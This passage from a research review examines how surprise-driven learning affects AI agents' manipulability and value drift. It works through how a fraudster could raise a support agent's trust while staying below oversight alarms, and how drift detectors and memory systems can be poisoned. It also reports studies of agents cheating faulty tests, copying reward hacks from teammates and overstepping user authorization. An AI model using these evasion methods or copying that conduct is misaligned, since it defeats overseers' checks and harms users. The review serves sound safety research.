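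These studies are hard to combine because they measure surprise in different ways. Sun and colleagues used the probability of one keyword, Riché and colleagues used the loss at the start of training, and Dubiński and colleagues used the log-likelihood of whole sets of answers. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly an instruction brought out a trait, and Tan and colleagues mostly inferred surprise from the instruction's effects. A text with one very surprising word can have the same average surprise as a text that is slightly odd throughout, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of the first would spread further.

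These experiments show how surprising data affects models under ordinary training, where the learning rate is constant or follows a fixed schedule. None of them used surprise to control the rate. A surprise-driven learner would raise its rate on the examples whose effects already seem to spread most beyond the training task, which could make the spread worse. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same data, one at a steady rate and one at a rate that rises with surprise, until both have learned the narrow task equally well, and then compare their behavior outside that task.

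## Can someone steer an agent by controlling what surprises it?

Someone who controls much of what an agent sees can probably steer it, and surprise-driven plasticity can make steering faster. It can also help the agent recover, and it doesn't necessarily make the agent easier to steer in small steps. No published experiment seems to have compared a surprise-driven learner with one that learns at a fixed rate under the same attack. The evidence comes from arithmetic, classifiers that adapt to their input, small chat models that learn during a conversation, experiments on fear in rats and people, and agents with text memories.

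### Raising an agent's trust

Suppose the support agent's trust in urgent, unverified requests runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0. A fraudster wants to raise it to 0.8, well above the 0.6 at which the agent stops checking identities. Requests arrive in batches, and after each batch the agent learns what share were honest. Surprise is the size of the agent's prediction error. A surprise-driven agent learns at a rate of 0.1, but switches to 0.5 for any batch where surprise exceeds 0.2. These figures are illustrative.

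The fraudster manufactures a change by sending batches in which every request is honest. A steady learner with a rate of 0.1 takes 16 batches to pass 0.8. The surprise-driven agent takes only three, moving from 0 to 0.50, 0.75 and then 0.875.

To shift the agent's trust gradually, the attacker mixes honest and fraudulent requests so that each batch scores exactly 0.2 more than the agent expects. Each batch raises trust by 0.02. He needs 40 batches, but none triggers the higher rate.

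| Learner | Batches needed, all honest | Batches needed, always 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, rate 0.1 | 16 | 40 |
| Steady, rate 0.3 | 5 | 14 |
| Steady, rate 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Surprise-driven, 0.1 rising to 0.5 | 3 | 40 |

The safety of a surprise-driven agent depends heavily on whether someone checks its large surprises. If nobody does, the fraudster picks the quicker method, and the agent is as easy to move as the fastest steady learner. If overseers review every batch that misses by more than 0.2, he has to use the gradual shift, and the agent is as hard to move as the slowest steady learner. Overseers could set the same alarm on a steady learner, but he would still need only 14 batches to move one with a learning rate of 0.3.

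A steady rate of 0.1 looks safest in both columns, but an agent that slow would take 16 batches to adjust if urgent requests really became honest.

### Faking a change

Engineers who build classifiers for streams of data have worried for some years that someone could deliberately manufacture a change in the data. Many of their systems use a drift detector, a program that monitors the classifier's errors or its input for signs of change. The system starts saving recent examples when the detector gives a warning, and after a full alarm it replaces the old classifier with one trained on those examples. This is close to a learning rate of 1.

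Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker could exploit this. Scattered false examples would not set off the alarm, but they could slow the system's response to a real change. A coherent set of false examples could set off the alarm when the real data haven't changed, and the system would then replace a good classifier with one trained partly on the attacker's data. Korycki and Krawczyk say existing detectors can't distinguish a staged change from a real one because they measure how much the data differ without examining what the new examples contain.

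They were introducing their own detector, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of other detectors. But their argument follows from how these systems work, and it matches the earlier calculation, in which a learner that can't tell staged tickets from real changes should never be more than 50% confident that a change is real.

### Making the world look erratic

Manufactured volatility works on learners whose raised learning rate carries over to later observations, such as the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter. The fraudster first sends erratic batches until the agent estimates that its environment changes often. If the learning rate then stays at 0.5 for a while, a gradual shift that keeps 0.2 ahead of the agent's estimate takes 8 batches instead of 40.

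The erratic batches contain many large surprises, so an alarm would detect them. But they don't have to involve identity checks. If the agent uses one learning rate for everything, confusing news about refunds would also make it learn faster about strangers, much as an irrelevant sound slightly changed how much people learned from the next number.

This method could also backfire. A learner that infers both volatility and noise would attribute rapid alternation to noise and learn more slowly, so the fraudster would have to send runs of similar batches instead. Iigaya's surprise detector and the optimiser Adam would also respond less after a run of erratic input. Of the three patterns, manufactured volatility depends most on knowing how the agent learns.

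### Shifts that set off no alarm

The alarm misses the gradual shift in the example only because it evaluates each batch separately. Over the 40 batches, the share of honest requests rises from 0.20 to 0.98. It averages 0.29 in the first ten batches and 0.89 in the last ten, so an overseer who compared the two averages would see the change immediately.

Comparing longer stretches can also miss changes. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved that many common detectors miss some changes completely, even with unlimited data. A detector that compares two adjacent periods of equal length can't detect a pattern that repeats once per period. If the shop compared each week with the week before, it would miss a fraudster who sent fraudulent requests only on Sundays, because both weeks would contain the same mix of requests.

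In simulated streams of 1,000 observations, the detectors missed the changes that the theory predicted they would miss, with one exception among the combinations tested. Hinder and colleagues add that such hidden changes may be numerically unstable, so a small error in timing could make them detectable. Detectors that look for any change within a single period aren't vulnerable to this kind of hiding.

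Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that attackers can work around a filter for unusual input. These classifiers use test-time adaptation, adjusting their weights to the unlabelled pictures they receive in use. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one user's doctored pictures could make such a classifier worse for everyone else.

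One kind of attack used pictures with high entropy, meaning that the classifier spread its probability over many possible labels. Learning only from pictures that the classifier is confident about is a simple defence that makes this attack less effective. Su and colleagues therefore designed another attack whose pictures left the classifier confident of a wrong label. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, not how surprising an outcome is, but attackers would probably respond similarly to a learner that ignores surprising input, by using input that looks normal.

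They also found the classifiers more robust than earlier work had suggested. Attackers in that work had unrealistic advantages, such as access to the classifier's current weights or to other users' pictures.

Later work made the damage harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that works only through the pictures a classifier receives in use. The classifier comes to mislabel pictures that carry a particular trigger, but its other predictions look normal, so overseers who track only its overall accuracy might miss the attack. The experiments on these two attacks did not test the effect of surprise, because they did not compare classifiers that learn more from surprising pictures with classifiers that don't.

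### The nearest thing to a direct test

The closest experiment used chat models that learn more from surprising messages. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, simulated a service that trains a small adapter on each message a user sends and discards it when the conversation ends. The service measures surprise by log-perplexity, which is the message's average Shannon surprise per token. It then weights the message as follows:

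weight = 0.1 × e^(surprise − threshold), or 0 if the surprise is not above the threshold

A message with a surprise of 5 nats therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a surprise of 4.

The researchers ran 100 scripted conversations, each of which moved by degrees towards a harmful request. They ran every conversation twice, once with the updates switched on and once with the weights frozen. The table shows how often the model complied with the final request, first in a single answer and then in at least one of ten:

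| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, learning | Ten answers, frozen | Ten answers, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Training on one answer raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points, and training on ten raised it by 22. Most of the increase disappeared when the models answered the same messages but trained on something else, such as harmless text on the same topic.

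This is good evidence that learning during use makes these models easier to manipulate, at least for the length of a conversation. It doesn't show that weighting messages by surprise caused the effect, because Feng and colleagues did not report results for a rule that weights all messages equally.

When the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to 3, the success rates changed by at most 4 points. But at most 2% of the messages fell below the higher threshold. Raising it also divides every remaining weight by about 20, but the researchers used a version of Adam, which largely cancels a uniform change in the size of the gradients. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about whether surprise matters.

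The conversations also resemble a gradual shift more than a manufactured change, because they moved toward the request in small steps. Shuffling the earlier messages made the attack less successful, whether or not the model was learning. A perplexity-based detector of unsafe adaptation flagged none of the successful attacks.

To isolate the effect of surprise, researchers could train two models on the same conversations, one with equal weights and the other with weights that rise with surprise. They would first have to adjust the two weighting rules so that both models learned harmless new material equally well. Otherwise the surprise-driven model might do worse only because it learned more overall.

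### The same plasticity speeds recovery

An agent that learns a false lesson quickly may also unlearn it quickly. Suppose the fraudster has raised the support agent's trust to 0.8 and then stops. The urgent requests that remain are all fraudulent, so each batch now scores 0. At a rate of 0.5, trust falls to 0.4 after one batch and 0.2 after two. At a steady rate of 0.1, trust takes 14 batches to fall that far.

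The surprise-driven agent resumes checking identities after one batch, compared with three for the steady learner. Its learning rate also rises when it needs to, because a fraudulent batch is very surprising to an agent that expects 80% honesty.

This is a serious reply to the worry about manipulation, because it means a fast learner may spend less time in a bad state than a slow one. But fast recovery doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, so one batch is enough if the fraudster needs only one unlocked account.

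Recovery also depends on the agent seeing enough true evidence. If it finds out what happened in only one batch in ten, the two batches become about 20 and the 14 become about 140. An agent that has stopped checking identities may hear about a fraud only when the account's owner complains, so it may see little of this evidence when its trust is too high.

Suppose the fraudster keeps going, staging four batches out of every five and letting the fifth show the true state. A steady learner with a rate of 0.1 ends up moving between about 0.76 and 0.84, and never checks identities. The surprise-driven agent drops to about 0.44 after each true batch, checks identities in the next one, and then climbs back above 0.60. It does better than the steady learner but is still wrong most of the time.

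Recovery can also fail if the learning rate has fallen by the time true evidence arrives. Some designs, such as the stability scores of Khanda and colleagues, protect what the agent learned from surprising events against later changes. If the rate had dropped to 0.01 after the attack, the agent would need 138 fraudulent batches to lower its trust to 0.2.

A milder correction might not raise the learning rate. If trust is 0.8 and the next batch is 60% honest, the error is exactly 0.2 and the agent learns at the lower rate. A fraudster could protect his gains by mixing in enough honest requests to keep the error small.

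### Small steps can change more than shocks

In this arithmetic, the agent has a single estimate, and each lesson overwrites part of the last one. Experiments on fear suggest that animals, by contrast, can store a new memory beside the old one after a large surprise, while a series of small surprises changes the old memory.

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) taught rats to fear a tone by following it with a foot shock three times (*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*). The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 more times. This procedure, called extinction, normally reduces the fear, but the fear often returns later.

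The researchers varied how the shocks ended. In the standard group, the shocks stopped at once. In the gradual group, five of the first 15 tones still came with a shock, at longer and longer intervals. A third group also received five shocks during the first 15 tones, but at shorter and shorter intervals. No group received shocks during the last nine tones.

In one experiment, the researchers tested the rats again after a month. In another, they gave them two shocks without the tone the next day and tested them a day later. The table shows the percentage of the tone that the rats spent frozen in fear:

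| Group | End of extinction | A month later | End of extinction | After two more shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

After the two reminder shocks, freezing rose by 41 percentage points in the standard group but by only 6 in the gradual group. The number of shocks during extinction can't explain the difference, since the reverse group received just as many and its fear came back.

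Gershman and colleagues argue that animals group their experiences by what seems to be causing them. When the shocks stop abruptly, the prediction errors are so large that the rat infers a new situation and stores a separate memory for it, so the old fear stays intact and can return. When the shocks fade out, each error is small enough that the rat infers the situation hasn't changed and revises the old memory.

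The gradual method worked less well at first. On the day after extinction, rats in the gradual and reverse groups froze more than those in the standard group. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) corrected the study in *Corrigendum* by removing a rat that had no data for the test after a month, and the main result stood.

Other researchers have partly confirmed the effect. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks over three days instead of making them rarer. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats whose shocks had stopped at once. In a second experiment, the difference after two weeks was not statistically significant, but a clear one appeared after a reminder shock. Each group had only eight rats. Giving the same weaker shocks in a scrambled order removed the benefit, as Cochran and Cisler's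 existing model, which the study was testing, had predicted.

The evidence in people is weaker. In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* (Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues, 2015), 31 students learned to associate a virtual spider with a blast of air to the neck. Fading out the blasts reduced the return of fear measured by the startle reflex, but made no significant difference to how much the students sweated or how likely they thought another blast was.

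The support agent's caution towards strangers resembles the rats' fear, and the fraudster is trying to extinguish that caution. If the agent learned as the rats seem to, a sudden run of honest requests would suppress its caution but leave it stored, and a couple of frauds would bring it back. A gradual shift towards honest requests would weaken the stored caution, so less of it would return.

The largest surprises may not do the most damage, because a large surprise may change a learner's behavior only temporarily, while a gradual shift may change it permanently. A fraudster who wants access to one account might therefore prefer to stage a large surprise, and someone who wants to change the agent's values permanently might prefer small steps.

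An AI agent would get this protection only if it stores surprising lessons separately. The version of SpikeSuM with several modules does this, and so does a text memory if the agent adds new notes without rewriting old ones. A model that trains all its weights on every ticket doesn't keep lessons separate, so a large surprise may overwrite earlier learning.

### Attacks on text memory

Most agents in use today store lasting lessons as text, and researchers tested attacks on these memories extensively in 2026. The attacks had high success rates, but none of the tests below measured surprise.

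Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested six language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5. They changed one part of the process by which an agent forms its memory and then checked whether the agent made the intended bad decision. They counted only questions that the agent answered properly both with no memory and with an untampered one. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models on multiple-choice questions:

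| What the researchers changed | Success rate | Bearing on surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The text written to memory | 20–91% | None |
| The evidence, by adding false records | 19–79% | None |
| The contexts that true experiences came from | 47–71% | Little |
| Which true experiences the agent kept | 52–84% | Indirect |
| The order in which it processed them | 37–95% | Indirect |

The false notes and records show only that someone can change what an agent does by corrupting its memory. The last two rows are more interesting because every experience in them was genuine.

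In the retention test, both versions of the agent drew on the same pool of experiences and kept the same number of them, but kept different ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 29% of the questions when it formed its memory from the poorly chosen subset, and on 96% with the full pool. For Claude-Sonnet-5, the figures were 48% and 94%.

An agent that keeps whatever surprises it also chooses a subset. A manipulator could influence what it keeps without writing any false notes, by making the events he wants it to remember more striking than the rest. This is an inference, because Pan and colleagues picked the subsets themselves and did not test what an agent would choose to keep.

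In the order test, the agent processed the same experiences in a different sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly 78% of the time when the order was random and 42% when the researchers had arranged it to mislead the agent. Claude-Sonnet-5's rate fell from 84% to 62%. The effect depended partly on which experience came last and on how the memory was updated.

A high learning rate would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the support agent starts with a trust of 0 and sees three wholly honest batches and three wholly fraudulent ones. At a rate of 0.5, its trust ends at 0.88 if the honest batches come last and at 0.11 if they come first. At a rate of 0.1, it ends at 0.27 and 0.20. The agents' sensitivity to order therefore fits a learner that weights recent events heavily, but it doesn't show that surprise sets the weight.

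These controlled tests measure how easily memories go wrong, so they don't show how often an outsider could cause the same errors in a working product. Most attackers lack the access needed to choose what an agent keeps or the order in which it processes its experiences.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less control in *MemoryDojo*. They placed one malicious instruction in something the agent read during its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, the instruction influenced 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When they tailored the wording to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

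In sequences of up to 60 tasks, the poisoned instruction's influence faded over time in four of the memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it continued to affect about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The agents also copied the instruction into new notes. Before the researchers tailored the wording, these copies contributed to 18% to 40% of the later sessions in which the memory returned any poisoned material. In those cases, deleting the original note would not have been enough to remove the instruction.

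The instruction had much less effect on agents that already had about 50 harmless conversations in memory, influencing at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. A full memory seems to work somewhat like a low learning rate, because a single new note gets only a small share of the agent's attention. An agent that gave priority to surprising notes would lose some of this protection, although Yang and colleagues did not test one.

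Attackers may be able to steer an agent without controlling what surprises it. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) biased personal agents with opinions that looked like ordinary social media comments. In two kinds of task, the agents' later answers followed the planted opinion at least 96% of the time with six lighter models and 91% with GPT-5.5. The attack works only if the user installs a malicious add-on. This add-on decides what the agent remembers, so the attacker gains little from also controlling what surprises it.

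## Would an agent's values drift with no one attacking it?

An agent's values could probably drift with no one attacking it. In several experiments, agents that learned only from harmless tasks became more willing to carry out harmful requests. None of these experiments measured surprise, so any claim here about how surprise-driven plasticity would affect drift is an inference.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The agent could learn from data that nobody selected with alignment in mind, reorganise its goals by reflecting on them, or pick up values from other copies of itself through shared memory.

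### Learning from whatever the job brings

Before releasing a model, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. They have much less control over what a deployed agent learns from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, one of the essays in the series, compares learning on the job to an extra stage of training with a new objective, doing the job well. The agent would come to resemble whatever kind of agent does best on that objective.

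The data don't have to contain anything harmful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents built on seven models complete ordinary tasks and keep notes on what had worked. The agents then received harmful requests. Their weights never changed. The table gives the share of harmful web requests that five of the agents carried out:

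| Model | Before learning | With learned notes | With padding instead of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions that made the prompt just as long. The agents then behaved almost as they had before learning, so the content of the notes caused the change. The researchers also read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most of those notes described how to carry out a task. An agent that takes notes only on tasks it should do collects no examples of when to refuse.

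*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger decline in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had summarised its lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks.

They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Of these results, this is the closest to surprise-driven drift, since one incident changed the agent more than dozens of routine rounds did. But ten requests is a very small test, and nobody measured how much the rating differed from what the agent expected.

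Safety seems to decline more gradually when models train their own weights. Shao and colleagues tracked two small models through 200 steps of training on coding problems the models set themselves, and safety fell steadily. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, put three small models through 500 steps of self-training, and the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 96–99% to 70–75%. These results show that self-training can reduce a model's refusals, but they are weaker evidence about learning on the job because the models practised on exercises.

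Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. The researchers searched for safety tests that the copies would pass and the learning assistants would fail. Across all the tests they tried, the learners failed 32% and the copies 24%. On the 720 tests they selected, the learners failed 316 and the copies none, but that contrast is misleading because of how the tests were chosen. The learned changes could be small, as when one assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

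Some failures of long-running agents may come from lost skill rather than changed values. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that agents can become less reliable as their memories change from session to session, even when their weights are frozen.

Surprise-driven plasticity could speed up this kind of drift or slow it down. If the bad lessons come from rare, striking events, such as an unexpectedly well-rated refund, a surprise-driven agent would learn them faster. If they come from thousands of tickets closed a little too quickly, it would drift more slowly than a steady learner with a higher base learning rate, because routine tickets don't surprise it. The notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments recorded ordinary successes and still did harm, so much of the measured decline may not depend on surprise.

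### When an agent changes its own data

A working agent's actions change the data it later learns from, which breaks the statistical models' assumption that a learner's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given in 2025 and 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan lists this feedback loop, "auto-induced data distribution shift", among the problems that continual learning makes worse.

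Suppose the support agent can answer a complaint with a refund or with an explanation of the shop's policy, and it chooses the one it expects to get good ratings more often. It expects good ratings for 60% of explanations and 50% of refunds. It gives a refund anyway and gets a good rating. At a learning rate of 0.10, its estimate for refunds rises to 55% and it keeps giving explanations. At a learning rate of 0.50, the estimate rises to 75% and the agent switches to refunds.

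From then on, the agent sees ratings only for refunds. Customers like refunds, so the ratings reinforce the new habit, and the agent learns nothing new about explanations. Suppose its learning rate is 0.50 when its estimate misses by more than 0.2, and 0.10 otherwise. One more good rating raises the estimate to 0.875. The estimate then misses further good ratings by 0.125 or less, so the rate drops back to 0.10, which helps preserve the change that surprise-driven plasticity quickly produced.

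A single bad rating would lower the estimate to 0.44 and end the habit, but customers who get refunds rarely complain. The ratings also don't reflect the money the shop loses on refunds. Only the agent's belief about ratings has changed. But if it wrote itself a note to offer refunds first, it might follow that note even where ratings didn't matter.

A feedback loop can also correct an agent. If an agent became known for skipping identity checks, it would attract fraudsters, and the frauds would be evidence against skipping them. A surprise-driven agent would respond to that evidence sooner than one that learns at a slow, steady rate.

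Chan warns that a learning agent might also adapt to evaluations that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results serve as feedback. The support agent could learn to be careful with the kinds of ticket that appear in tests but stay careless with the rest.

### Reflection that reorganises goals

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. One form of this, described in the forum essay, is value systematization, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for learning to treat existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about maximising total welfare has systematised their values. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a willingness to kill people to end all suffering.

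According to the essay, agents are likely to reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, when they face situations where people's preferences are unclear, and when their understanding of the world changes. Developers may also encourage reflection as part of alignment training. A support agent told to be both helpful and careful might conclude, after many conflicts between the two, that caution matters only because it helps customers. It could then skip the identity check whenever a customer objected to it.

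Such conclusions used to disappear at the end of a session, but an agent with a lasting memory can keep them. The argument is theoretical, and according to the essay, several other researchers disagree about what would trigger value systematization.

If surprising events made the agent stop and think, surprise-driven plasticity would probably lead it to reflect more, since conflicts and unfamiliar situations are often surprising. Whether its conclusions lasted would depend on how it measured surprise. A model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, so a memory that favoured text with high Shannon surprise would tend to keep the record of a strange event and discard the agent's thoughts about it. A memory that measured how much the agent's beliefs had changed might do the opposite, because a conclusion that reorganised many goals would score highly.

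### Values that spread between agents

Copies of an agent could share a memory or even weight updates, so a change in one could reach the others. Coding assistants that work from the same instruction file already do this in a simple way. The forum essay cites AI safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that value on to later copies, unlike one that only wants to close today's tickets.

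*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even a small share of biased memories can distort an agent's tool use almost as much as possible.

The best evidence that bad behaviour can pass between agents through a shared record comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to cheat the test and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

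When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, the share of agents that cheated after seeing one fell to 34%. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread on one programming problem, but on another every agent followed the rule.

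These agents had fixed weights. The cheating they picked up carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but hardly at all through written notes. On a second problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated if the first problem's record had contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if that record had been empty. When a fresh agent took on the second problem with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The agents seem to have adopted a local norm, or simply copied a trick that worked, without a lasting change in values.

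The first accepted cheat made the most difference. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheats in view to 86% with one and 94% with three. A strong response to surprise would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler process in which agents learn from one example what works and what the system allows.

If a shared memory gave priority to surprising notes, an odd value would probably spread faster at first. Once most copies of the agent held it, notes expressing it would no longer be surprising, and the memory would start to give priority to notes from copies that disagreed. Surprise-driven plasticity might therefore also help to end the spread, provided that some copies still held the old values.

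### Drift within a single session

Researchers have also measured drift within single sessions, where the weights stay fixed and only the context changes. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether long coding sessions change how a model presents itself. The researchers copied a session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python.

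Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant style. After reading one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length. The session was recorded with Claude, so for most of the models the test measured how they responded to another model's transcript.

Across 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. Coding tools compact long sessions by replacing earlier material with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap between the real session and the filler changed by an average of −0.03 points, so compaction had little effect on the drift. One short exchange reminding the model how to behave largely restored its usual style.

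These results are weak evidence about values because they concern how a model talks, and the judge models disagreed even about the direction of the average change across the 57 sessions. Text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real history did, so particular events in a session, surprising or not, don't seem to have caused the drift.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured actions instead. It tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details.

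The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. They rarely needed to, since at least one model finished 86% of the tasks without overstepping. Models that overstepped less also tended to complete fewer tasks, so their restraint may partly reflect a lack of ability. The most common problem was collecting too much data, which happened mostly in the first half of a run.

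These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks whose shortcuts had already tempted models in trial runs. They also don't show that the agents' values changed. An agent that reads a manager's mailbox a few steps into its first task may have been willing to do so from the start.

### The first weeks of a deployment

When the support agent starts work at a new shop, the products, customers and rules are all unfamiliar. If it learns more when surprised, it may spend much of its first few weeks at its highest learning rate. Its early experiences could then shape it more than later ones, and a few bad incentives early on could do more damage than they would later.

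How long this period lasts would depend on the measure of surprise. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about shops and complaints, so the wording of most tickets would have low Shannon surprise from the first day. Outcomes might stay surprising for longer, because the agent would have to learn from experience which of this shop's customers are honest.

The measured declines in safety tend to start early. When Zhao and colleagues tested agents on household tasks after every 20 steps of learning, harmful behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no agent returned to its original level. In longer runs of about 800 steps, safety declined further. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the refusal rate of self-trained models fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 of 500 steps.

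But a learner with a constant learning rate also changes most at the beginning. At a rate of 0.10, it covers 65% of the distance to a fixed target in its first ten steps and 23% in the next ten. An agent that starts with an empty memory would show a similar pattern, because each new note makes up a smaller share of its memory. So the early declines aren't evidence that unfamiliar input raised the agents' plasticity.

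Researchers could test for drift without an attacker by letting an agent settle into one job, moving it to an unfamiliar one and measuring what fraction of each prediction error it corrects. A surprise-driven learner would correct a larger fraction after the move, while a steady learner would correct the same fraction and make larger changes only because its errors were larger. Researchers could also repeat the agent's safety tests throughout to see whether its refusals changed fastest after the move.

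## What is lost if learning is slowed or values are frozen?

Slowing an agent's learning protects what it already knows, but it also preserves old mistakes and can leave the agent unable to adjust to real change. Freezing its values has a similar drawback, because nobody can then correct them. How serious these drawbacks are depends on how the world changes and on who can still update the agent. The measurements below come from small networks, simulated robots and language models trained in stages, and hardly any of them bear directly on values. The argument about freezing values is theoretical.

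### Protecting the weights that matter

A crude way to slow a network's learning is to hold every weight near its old value. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried this on a network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and then had to recognise them with the pixels shuffled. With ordinary training, the network learned the new task and forgot the old one. When every weight was pulled equally strongly toward its old value, the network remembered much more of the old task but couldn't learn the new one properly.

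Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, pulls harder on the weights that matter more. While the network learns a new task, it minimises:

total loss = loss on the new task + sum over all weights of (λ / 2) × F × (weight − old weight)²

The setting λ determines how much the old task counts. F, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's predictions on the old task depend on that weight. The penalty pulls the weight back toward the value it had after the old task, and the pull is stronger when F is larger.

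For example, if a weight was 0 after the old task and the loss on the new task is ½ × (weight − 1)², training on the new task alone would move the weight to 1. With the penalty, it settles at 1 / (1 + λF). If λF is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.91, and if λF is 9, it moves only to 0.10.

With this method, the network learned several shuffled versions of the digits while still doing well on the earlier ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games in turn. Agents without the penalty never learned to play more than one game, while those with it learned several.

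The penalty protects whatever the network did on the data used to calculate F. If developers calculated F from tickets on which the support agent insists on an identity check, the penalty would resist changes to that habit. It would protect a bad habit just as strongly, and would do little to protect a disposition that those tickets never elicited. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) states that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that other researchers have questioned its use for longer sequences of tasks.

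### Old facts that won't update

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses the term "catastrophic memorizing" for the opposite of forgetting, when a model can't replace facts that are no longer true. The researchers tested eight ways of updating the language model Qwen3-8B. In one test, they checked whether the model learned facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia while keeping those that had stayed the same.

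One method, SDFT, uses the model's previous version as a teacher, so training pulls the new version towards the old one's answers. It struggled to learn the changed facts, and its score on unchanged facts still fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions but doesn't change its weights, learned the most changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had the best balance between learning changed facts and retaining unchanged ones.

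The ranking was very different when the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise. The signal was weak and the market changed from year to year. After training on reports up to 2020, SDFT predicted later years with about 62% accuracy, while GRPO got worse. A strong pull towards the past therefore helped when the evidence was noisy but hurt when specific facts had changed. These results come from one fairly small model, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

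### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity without anyone intending it, when long training leaves it less able to learn anything new. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, since a network could remember all its old tasks and still fail to learn the next one.

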